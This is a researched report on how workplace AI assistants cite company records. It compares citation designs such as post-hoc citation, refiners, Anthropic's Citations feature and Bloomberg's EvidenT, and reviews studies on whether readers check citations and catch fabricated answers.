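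Keeping records private doesn't prevent the other kind of unfaithful citation, where the model uses one record and cites another. Command-R+ was much more likely to cite a doctored passage when the passage was relevant to the question than when it was random, and an office search returns many relevant records that share the same names and phrases. If the assistant takes the notice period from the Harbor draft and cites the contract, nobody is misled, because the two clauses match. But the renewal dates differ, so an employee who asks for that date could get October 31 from the draft and a link to a contract that lists September 30.

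## Which ways of producing and checking citations work best?

For questions whose answers are written in the records, the most promising design copies out passages, checks the copies with software, and only then writes an answer. Bloomberg's EvidenT assistant works this way. In tests on employees' real questions, it never cited a page that its search hadn't retrieved, though this result alone doesn't show that the cited pages supported its answers. The design is poorly suited to questions that require judgment or a synthesis of many records. Nobody has compared all the main designs on the same workplace questions, so any ranking depends partly on what each design can guarantee.

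### What each design can guarantee

| Design | What software can guarantee | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out links as it answers | Nothing | It links to a "Harbor renewal memo" that doesn't exist |
| The model cites numbered records as it answers | The cited record exists | It cites the signed contract for a 5% price rise |
| Software or a second model adds citations afterwards | The cited record exists | The price rise is already in the answer |
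| A citation feature copies the cited text from the record | The quoted words are in the record | The quoted clause doesn't mention price |
| The model extracts passages before it answers | The passages closely match a record | The passages come from the leftover draft |
| A judge deletes unsupported sentences | Every remaining sentence passed the judge | The judge makes a mistake |

The first four designs control where a link leads. They can make a fabrication easier to catch, but they affect how often the model fabricates only indirectly, if at all. The other two, extraction and deletion, act on the claims themselves. None of the six can detect whether the record is out of date.

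### Citing during or after writing

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing sources while generating an answer with adding citations afterward. They tested on four public datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly every method. They measured "coverage", the share of the expected sources that appeared in the response, and "citation correctness", which combines citation precision and recall.

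Saxena and colleagues' main results come from the most elaborate method of each type. On ALCE, the post-hoc method reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the generation-time method. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the generation-time method reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while the post-hoc method scored about 75% on both. They recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses and generation-time citation where precision matters most.

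However, these methods differ in more than timing. The generation-time method has the model reason step by step, while the post-hoc method searches repeatedly and verifies its citations. Comparing the simpler versions is fairer because both use ordinary search.

| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Seconds, during | Seconds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
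| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Long documents | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Scientific papers | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Saxena and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and correctness. Post-hoc citation had higher coverage on all four datasets, and generation-time citation had higher correctness on three, though the gaps are often small. Saxena and colleagues' conclusion that generation-time citation is slower doesn't hold here because it comes from the step-by-step method, which took about 17 seconds on two of the datasets.

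Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The best result on ALCE, 88% correctness with perfect precision, came from a post-hoc prompt that used no search. Adding search cut correctness to 34%, which contradicts the paper's finding that search improved citations on every dataset. The paper also defines coverage and citation recall in almost the same way, yet one method tested on FEVER scored 27% on coverage and 88% on recall.

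Two annotators from a university library also checked 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. Cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the post-hoc responses and 69% of the generation-time ones. These averages mix simple and elaborate methods, so they don't isolate the effect of when citations were added. They are also weak evidence about fabrication, because on FEVER the post-hoc methods added a source to a claim that someone else had already written, so they could not have invented the claim.

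Qian and colleagues tested a simpler method of post-hoc citation and got less favorable results. They removed the citations from finished answers and added new ones wherever a sentence's wording was similar enough to a source. This improved the citations for Llama 2 7B, which was bad at citing, but made them worse for Llama 3 8B. Matching words is probably too crude to improve on a model that already cites fairly well.

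Post-hoc citation can also make a fabricated sentence look supported. If the software must find a source for every sentence, it will probably link the invented Harbor price rise to the signed contract, the closest match. It needs to be able to return no source when nothing supports the sentence.

### Repairing citations without changing the answer

Qian and colleagues combined the two timings in a method called Generate-then-Refine. One model writes an answer with citations. A second model, the refiner, then goes through the answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it reads the question and the sources and outputs the numbers of the sources the sentence should cite, without changing the wording.

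The refiner's training data came from existing answers. Their citations were removed, and an entailment judge tested every possible combination of sources for each sentence. The original citations weren't good enough to train on because only 69.5% of them contributed support. The table shows three of the results. Precision rose in all three, but recall, the share of fully supported sentences, rose slightly in two and fell in one.

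| Model and questions | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B (trained to cite), ASQA | 41.8% | 72.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebGLM-QA | 73.0% | 81.6% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5, ELI5 | 24.9% | 39.5% | 23.3% | 23.7% |

The refiner was mainly good at removing unhelpful citations. On ELI5, more than three-quarters of GPT-3.5's sentences still lacked full support after refinement. Some of these sentences may have been harmless remarks, or supported in ways the judge missed, but better citations can't fix a sentence that no source supports. Qian and colleagues used the same judge in training and grading the refiner, which could have inflated the scores. They repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-3.5 as the judge and still found an improvement.

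For the sentence about the Harbor price rise, a good refiner would output no citation numbers. This would remove the misleading link but leave the sentence in the answer, where an employee might still believe it. A company could make the refiner more useful by having software flag or delete any factual sentence left without a source.

Citations can be corrected quickly after an answer is written. *CiteFix* (2025) compared several ways of doing this. Matching keywords and some surrounding context raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to no correction, and took at most 0.015 seconds per fact in nine out of ten cases. A small language model trained for the task achieved almost the same gain (13.7%) but took 0.389 seconds. Using a large language model for the matching gained only 7% and took 1.586 seconds. At those speeds, checking ten facts one after another would take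 about 0.15, 4 and 16 seconds, respectively.

*CiteFix* also reports a broader accuracy score, but an answer can pass even if it contains one hallucinated fact, so a company that wants fewer fabricated answers needs a stricter test.

Another approach is to train the model to correct its own citations. *FineRef* (2026) first shows a model examples of flawed attempts followed by a critique and a correction. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the critiques and corrections. The method targets citations that don't match their sentence or are irrelevant to it.

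Training can also change what the model writes in the first place. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a model 0.2 points for each sentence its citations supported and 0.2 for each useful citation. They subtracted 0.2 for each sentence or citation that failed. The five-sentence Harbor answer scored earlier would get 0.6 points. Dropping its two invented sentences would raise that to 1.2, so the training directly discourages fabrication.

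Huang and colleagues also rewarded answers for containing the correct facts. With this training, the small LLaMA-2-7B beat ChatGPT by an average of 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on three sets of questions. A company could apply the citation rewards to its own records, but to reward correct facts, someone would have to write questions with known answers.

### Letting software copy the quotation

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that lets developers get citations from Claude without a special prompt. Software splits each document into sentences, and Claude marks the sentences that support each part of its answer. The software then converts those marks into locations (page ranges for PDFs, character ranges for plain text) and copies the text there.

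Because software copies the quotation, Claude can't misquote it or cite a document it wasn't given. A May 2026 version of the documentation said citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers only the pointer, so Claude could still write that Harbor's price rises 5% and point to the renewal clause. The employee would see a real clause that doesn't mention price, which is much quicker to check than a link to a forty-page contract.

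The feature doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation either. When developers ask Claude to extract particular facts, Anthropic advises them to check that it returned a value and a citation for each one. If they demand only JSON, a format for structured data, Claude may produce few citations or none.

Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that has no readable text, so a scanned copy of the Harbor contract would have to go through text recognition first. Developers can attach a title and a note to each document. Claude reads these but can't cite them. For example, a developer could add a note to the old chat message explaining that a newer contract has replaced it. That might help Claude choose the right date, but the employee wouldn't see the note in the quotation.

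A related feature, described in Anthropic's *Search results*, lets a company supply passages from its own search, each with a source and a title. Claude can only cite whole blocks of text, so if the company supplies the Harbor contract as a single block, every citation to it returns the entire contract. The employee has much less to read if each clause or chat message is a separate block.

The published success figures come from the vendor and one of its customers. Anthropic (2025) said its citation feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% in internal tests, compared with most systems that developers built themselves. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two problems, and citations that point to real passages could eliminate both without making any claim better supported.

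### Bloomberg's EvidenT

The closest evidence from a workplace comes from Kabra and colleagues at Bloomberg, who tested an ordinary RAG assistant in a month-long pilot with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. The users worked in areas such as operations, legal and support, and asked about topics such as troubleshooting and internal policy. Kabra and colleagues prompted the model to answer only from the documents, cite their URLs, and reply "Not sufficient information to answer" if the documents didn't contain enough information.

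Users still encountered invented links and links to real pages that didn't contain the claim. Sometimes the link was right but the document was so long that they struggled to find the relevant text.

EvidenT was designed to fix these problems without retraining the model:

1. The search collects documents from several company systems.
2. The model copies out relevant passages word for word and gives the address of each source.
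3. Software compares each passage with its source and keeps, trims, relinks or drops it.
4. The model writes an answer using only the remaining passages, with a link after each sentence.
5. When an employee clicks a link, the source opens with the relevant text highlighted.

The comparison in step 3 uses overlapping sequences of five words:

overlap = five-word sequences in the passage that also appear in the source ÷ all five-word sequences in the passage

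If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is above zero but no more than 0.7, the software keeps only the matching part. If it is zero, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents. It corrects the link if one of them has an overlap above 0.7, and otherwise drops the passage.

Suppose the signed Harbor contract reads, "This agreement renews every September 30 unless either party gives 60 days' notice." The sentence has 13 words, so it has nine five-word sequences. The draft has the same sentence, but with October 31 as the date.

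| What the model extracts | Matching sequences | Overlap | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence, linked to the contract | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | Keeps it |
| The sentence plus "and the price rises 5%", linked to the contract | 9 of 14 | 0.64 | Cuts off the price rise |
| The exact sentence, linked to the chat message | 0 of 9 | 0 | Changes the link to the contract |
| "The price rises 5% at each renewal", linked to the contract | 0 of 3 | 0 | Drops it |
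| The exact sentence, linked to the draft | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | Keeps only "unless either party gives 60 days' notice", linked to the draft |

The first four results are what a company would want. In the last one, the software throws away the correct renewal date, even though the signed contract is among the retrieved documents. It looks for a better source only when the overlap is zero, and near-duplicates nearly always share some wording. Comparing every passage with all the retrieved documents and choosing the best match would fix this.

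Small errors can also pass the check if the passage is long. If the model copies a 50-word clause but changes "60" to "90" in the middle, the wrong number spoils only five of the clause's 46 five-word sequences. The overlap is 41 ÷ 46, or 0.89, so the software keeps the passage with the wrong notice period. One wrong word can get through in any passage of 21 words or more.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch the error in this clause, but in Bloomberg's tests that change reduced the share of passages kept from 91% to 81%. A separate check that numbers and dates match the source might work better.

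Such errors were probably rare. With the larger of the two models tested, 97.9% of the ten-word sequences in EvidenT's answers appeared in the cited documents. One wrong word usually stops ten sequences from matching, so the 2.1% that didn't match amount to at most about two wrong words per 1,000 sequences checked.

### What EvidenT's results show

Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared it with a prompt that asked for inline citations and another that required a citation after every sentence.

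| Method | Cited an unretrieved page, 8B | Cited an unretrieved page, 70B | Cited an approved document, 8B | Cited an approved document, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline citations | 31% | 18% | 52% | 73% |
| A citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% | 77% | 93% |

Requiring more citations made invented links more common. One likely reason is that each extra citation is another chance to make a mistake. If every citation carried the same independent risk, doubling the number of citations per answer would raise the 8B model's rate from 31% to 52% (1 − 0.69²), close to the 54% in the test. The same calculation gives 33% for the 70B model, but its measured rate was only 23%. Kabra and colleagues don't report how many citations the answers contained, so this explanation is a guess. The result is still a good reason to test a "cite every sentence" rule before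 adding it.

EvidenT's score of zero means only that every page it cited was among those retrieved. Both comparison prompts made the model write out web addresses. Having it cite numbered records instead would also rule out unretrieved pages, without extracting any passages. Kabra and colleagues didn't test this simpler design, so their results don't show how much extraction would add to it.

The approved-document results are more informative, because numbering the records wouldn't automatically improve them. EvidenT was 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than the other methods to cite a document that experts had approved for the question. But an answer can pass this test and still contain fabrications, like the five-sentence Harbor answer. The study doesn't report how many answers were correct or how often each method declined to answer. The scores also don't measure whether EvidenT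 left out more of the needed facts.

The best evidence about fabrication is how closely the answers followed their sources. About 99% of the five-word sequences in EvidenT's answers appeared in the cited documents, so very little of its text could have been invented. The other methods scored 31% to 44%, but that doesn't prove fabrication, since a good paraphrase also changes the wording.

The check on passages also found that the 8B model gave the wrong address for 24% of the passages it extracted, and the 70B model did so for 13.5%. When a model's copy departed from the source, the beginning was often still accurate, so trimming the rest is a sensible response. But an authentic passage can still be unhelpful. Two people reviewed the passages for 50 questions and judged only 42% of the 8B model's and 59% of the 70B model's to be fully relevant.

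Both Llama models date from 2024. Current models probably copy text and addresses more accurately, which would improve the comparison prompts' results and leave fewer errors for the check to catch. Kabra and colleagues list wikis, policy manuals, help articles and product documentation as sources, but no chat messages. A message such as "Renews June 30" has only three words, so the software would have no five-word sequence to compare. An assistant for Slack would need another rule for short messages.

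Bloomberg later deployed EvidenT to more than 200 employees for five months. Its rate of positive feedback was 28% higher in relative terms than the earlier assistant's, and users' relevance ratings improved by 19%. About 90% of users kept using it. Kabra and colleagues caution that the search, the interface and the mix of users could also have affected these results. Positive feedback, like customer engagement in Amazon's live test, doesn't measure fabrication.

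The extra step increased the average answer time only slightly, from 10 seconds with the ordinary assistant to about 12. Extracting the passages took about as long as writing a normal answer, but writing the final answer was quick because the model had much less to read.

### How much text should a citation show?

EvidenT highlights passages, and Anthropic's feature can point to a single sentence. Even a single sentence can include irrelevant material or leave out needed context. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The relevant sentence gives the year, 1981, but never names the reef, and more than half of it is about threats such as pollution. They would highlight only the clause with the year and an earlier clause that names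 the reef.

Chen and colleagues labeled 800 examples by hand to train models to cite this way. A single whole sentence was the right citation in only 15% of them. In 35%, the sentence contained irrelevant text, and in the other 50%, the reader needed more than one piece of text. The researchers chose the examples to include difficult cases, so these percentages don't show how often sentence-level citations fail in ordinary use.

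Missing context is probably common in office chat. A colleague may write "It renews June 30" in a thread where only the first message mentions Harbor. Highlighting the reply alone would leave the employee unsure which contract it refers to. A better citation would also show the first message and the reply's date, so the employee might notice that the reply is from 2024.

Shorter citations can also omit important conditions. If the assistant highlights "renews every September 30" and leaves out "unless either party gives 60 days' notice", the citation fully supports the date, but the employee doesn't see the condition they most need to know. For contracts and policies, showing the whole clause is usually safer.

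### Deleting unsupported sentences

An entailment judge can check the finished answer and remove whatever fails. Unlike EvidenT's word comparison, it can accept a good paraphrase and reject a sentence that combines the source's words in a misleading way. But judges also reject some supported claims and accept some false ones. In the tests by Leung and colleagues described earlier, even the most accurate judges rejected 18% of supported claims, and some judges missed up to 14% of certain planted errors.

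If an assistant wrote 100 claims, ten of them fabricated, a judge with those two error rates would delete about nine of the fabrications and 16 of the 90 supported claims. Fabrications would fall from 10% of the claims to about 2%, but employees would lose almost two supported claims for every fabrication removed. A judge that rejected 47% of supported claims would delete about 42 of them.

Some deletions also change the meaning of what remains. If the judge wrongly removes the sentence about Harbor's notice period, the employee still gets the right renewal date but may not realize there is a deadline. Putting a warning beside a doubtful sentence may therefore be better than deleting it, at least when the judge's confidence is low. The warning also shows the employee which source to open first.

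Judges can be slow as well. Kabra and colleagues estimate that systems with repeated checks or separate verification models take two to three times as long as a single answer. For Bloomberg's assistant, that would mean 20 to 30 seconds instead of 12. A company could limit the wait by using a judge only for contracts, legal policies and other subjects where a mistake is expensive.

### When quoting is not enough

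Answers that stay close to their sources can be awkward to read. In the Copy-Paste experiments, copying whole sentences improved support but often reduced fluency. EvidenT uses a second model call to make the passages read as one answer, but Kabra and colleagues don't report whether people found the result fluent. They say the system isn't intended for synthesis or heavy paraphrasing.

That restriction rules out some of the questions employees most want help with. If a manager asks whether any warehouse contract is likely to cause trouble this year, the answer may not appear in any record. The assistant has to compare renewal dates, notice periods and perhaps complaints in several chat threads, then draw its own conclusion. A strict word-overlap check would reject that conclusion even if it were sound, and so might a judge that read each source separately.

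A mixed design could handle such a question. The assistant would first extract and check the dates and notice periods, then present each with a citation and label the conclusion as an inference from them. The manager could quickly check the facts and decide whether they justify the conclusion. The model could still overlook a contract or reason badly, but it wouldn't have to cite a record for a conclusion that no record states.

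## Do citations help readers catch fabricated answers?

Citations help some readers catch wrong answers, but most readers don't open them, and people tend to trust an answer more when it has citations. In the most direct experiment, adding sources cut the share of people who accepted a wrong answer by 6 to 10 percentage points, but at least two-thirds still accepted it. The experiments covered general knowledge, policy debates and questions participants chose themselves, but none used employees' questions about company records. They show how people treat citations but don't measure how many errors an office would catch.

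### Do citations make an answer more believable?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, chosen at random. For some people, the citations were the top Google results for the answer. For others, they came from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite an unrelated page.

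Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that choosing them at random lowered it by 0.27. An answer with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than an answer with none.

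They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but they don't report a direct test of that 0.13-point difference. They also treat all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A safer reading is that people partly noticed the irrelevant sources but didn't trust those answers any less than answers with no sources.

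A much larger experiment supports the main finding. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The other links still worked, so the test doesn't show how people would react if every source were bad.

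Google's answer to a question about government policies to fight inflation contained a mistake that nobody had planted. It included measures for fighting *deflation* and cited an article about deflation. References still raised people's trust in that answer.

### How often do people look at the sources?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of participants did it at least once. Those who checked tended to trust the answers less. Checking may lower trust, or doubtful people may check more. After participants checked a citation, even a random one, their trust in the chatbot's next answers didn't change significantly.

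Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to make them check citations much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's citations had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%.

Citation layout affects hovering more than clicking. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. People hovered over sources about 24 to 27 times when the source details were always visible, and four or five times when they had to reveal them. Some of the extra hovers were probably accidental, because visible source cards take up more of the screen. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every layout and were lowest, at 0.32, when hovering over a citation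 opened a preview.

Slack's citations also offer a preview on hover, but fewer clicks may do less harm there than with long documents such as a forty-page contract. Employees don't need to open a chat message if the preview shows all of it.

Experts look at more sources when they have to find the answer themselves. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit, Laban and colleagues at Salesforce and Pennsylvania State University watched 21 people with technical expertise use both Google and one of three AI answer engines. On average, participants hovered over 12 sources and clicked four with Google, but hovered over about two and clicked one with an answer engine. The answer engines displayed only about four sources, which explains part of the gap. Participants were thinking aloud while researchers encouraged them to explore the links, so they probably checked more sources than they would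 have alone.

People say they are more careful than the click records suggest. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 77.3% said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. Researchers have a professional reason to check, and confirming that a paper exists takes less effort than reading it. Even so, a company that wants to know whether employees check citations would learn more from its click logs than from a survey.

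### Do the people who check notice the error?

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions incorrectly. Some of its answers included an explanation, and some included three links.

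| Theta's answer | Accepted when right, no sources | Accepted when right, with sources | Accepted when wrong, no sources | Accepted when wrong, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But even with sources, people accepted about 77% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Workplace assistants usually explain their answers, so the second row is the better guide. In that row, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 percentage points.

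Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they took about a minute longer per question. Nearly two-thirds of them still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

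People who checked sources did better in an earlier, smaller study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times.

Experts can catch many citation errors in their own fields. All 21 participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues, who asked about their areas of expertise, reported sources that didn't support the text or that the answer engine had misinterpreted. One recognized a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited source. An employee who asks when the Harbor contract renews usually doesn't have that kind of prior knowledge.

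A fabricated claim can also be harder to catch than Theta's mistakes. The pages that Kim and colleagues supplied often contained the correct answer, so a reader could catch the error from one sentence. The Harbor contract doesn't mention price, so nothing in it contradicts the invented 5% price rise. The employee has to read or search the whole document to be sure that the price rise isn't there.

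Citations may work better when they show the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that display the analytic steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about data. These citations raised people's ratings of correct claims and lowered their ratings of incorrect ones, compared with no explanation.

### What have workplaces recorded?

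Employees sometimes notice fabricated information but can mistake it for a leak of real data. Ucciferri and Fishkin (2026), in *Slack Content Design in the Age of AI*, write that soon after launch, customers reported that Slackbot seemed to be leaking private information. Slackbot had made the information up. Slack first changed a label, then tested designs that try to find the correct information automatically and let people read about why models hallucinate. Ucciferri and Fishkin don't say how many customers noticed the problem or whether citations helped them.

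Trials of workplace assistants could measure how many errors users miss. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates one that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. But a trial that only asks users which errors they noticed can't show how many they missed. Someone also has to check a random sample of answers against the records and compare the results with what users reported. Bloomberg's user ratings and Amazon's engagement figures don't show how many errors users missed either.

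### How many fabrications would get through?

A simple calculation shows how much checking can achieve. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 10% contain a fabrication, employees check 15% of answers, and a checker notices 70% of fabrications. If employees check sound and fabricated answers equally often, then:

unnoticed = answers × fabrication rate × (1 − share checked × share noticed)

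= 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.70) = 89.5

Of the 100 fabricated answers, employees check 15 and catch about 10 or 11. The other 89 or 90 get through.

| What changes | Fabricated | Checked | Noticed when checked | Unnoticed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 15% | 70% | 89.5 |
| Better links encourage checking | 10% | 30% | 70% | 79.0 |
| Citations reassure people, so they check less | 10% | 5% | 70% | 96.5 |
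| Checkers miss more | 10% | 15% | 37% | 94.5 |
| The model fabricates less | 8% | 15% | 70% | 71.6 |

Cutting the fabrication rate from 10% to 8% helps more than doubling the share of answers employees check. Employees would have to check about 41% of answers to get the same benefit from checking alone.

The calculation also shows why a count of noticed errors is a poor measure of an assistant's quality. Readers notice 10.5 errors per 1,000 answers when an assistant fabricates 10% of its answers and the office checks 15% of them, and the same number when it fabricates 3% and the office checks half.

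Employees could catch more fabricated answers by choosing better which answers to check. If they checked 40% of the fabricated ones, 72 would get through instead of 89.5. But people don't always choose well. Participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues clicked 1.72 sources on average when a debate question went against their own opinion, and 0.48 when it matched. A manager who hopes there is still time to leave the Harbor contract might check an answer that says the deadline has passed but accept one that gives a convenient date.

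The effect of citations also depends on trust, because employees can doubt an answer without checking it. Suppose that without citations, employees check 5% of answers by searching for the records themselves, and act on 80% of the fabrications they don't catch. They then act on about 77 fabricated answers per 1,000. With citations, they check 15% but find the remaining answers more convincing. If they act on 85% of the fabrications they miss, the total is about 76, almost no improvement. If they act on 90%, it is about 81, which is worse than having no citations.

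### What makes checking easy or hard at work?

The most useful link opens the source at the exact message or clause, as Bloomberg's EvidenT does for documents. For chat, the link also needs to show enough of the thread for the message to make sense, or the employee may have to scroll through many replies.

A citation that shows the source's date and author, rather than only a number, lets an employee judge the source without opening it. A posting date of March 2024 is a reason to look for something newer, and a message from the lawyer who negotiated the contract deserves more weight than one from a colleague who was guessing.

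Permissions can also stop readers from checking a source. If an employee pastes an answer into an email or a wider channel, colleagues may find that the link leads to a private conversation. They can see that a source exists but can't check it, which is perhaps the worst combination. An employee who changes teams may also lose access to the sources behind old answers.

The biggest advantage of a workplace is that someone often knows the answer. An employee can ask the author of a message whether it is still true, which is rarely possible with a web page. When an assistant replies in a shared channel, several people also have a chance to spot a mistake. If five colleagues read an answer and each independently has the example's 10.5% chance of catching a fabrication, the chance that at least one does is about 43% (1 − 0.895⁵). The real figure could be lower if everyone assumes someone else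 has checked, or much higher if one of the five manages the Harbor account.

Warnings could direct readers' attention to the doubtful parts of an answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, colored highlighting that marked statements as more or less certain lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger effect than the increase from references. But the highlighted answers had no links, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would prompt people to open a source.

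### Accountability or false authority?

Citations can be valuable even if employees rarely open them. Suppose the company misses the Harbor notice deadline because the assistant gave the date as June 30. The link takes an investigator to the old chat message, which someone can then mark as out of date. Without the link, the investigator would have to work out whether the assistant had retrieved the date or fabricated it. This works only if the company keeps both the answer and the source, and the model cited the record it actually used.

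One careful reader can also protect many others. If the assistant gives the same fabricated answer about travel expenses to 50 employees, and each has a 10.5% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. But this protects the others only if that person reports the error and someone fixes it. A button beside each citation for reporting a bad source would make this more likely.

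The opposing argument is that citations give unreliable answers undue authority. One participant told Venkit and colleagues, "you see a citation, you assume it's a valid source". A study by He and Liu found that a permanent sidebar of sources increased people's agreement with claims about the topic they were researching, but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance.

The effect on trust is small in the experiments, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers overall. That is a good reason to keep citations when they lead to relevant, accurate records. The case for keeping them is weaker when the records are long, outdated or inaccessible, because the citation still looks reassuring but checking it accomplishes little.

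Accountability also tends to help later users rather than the person who received the wrong answer. One reported error can prevent dozens more when employees ask the same question every week, but for a contract deadline that comes once a year, a link that explains the mistake afterward is no substitute for someone reading the clause in time.
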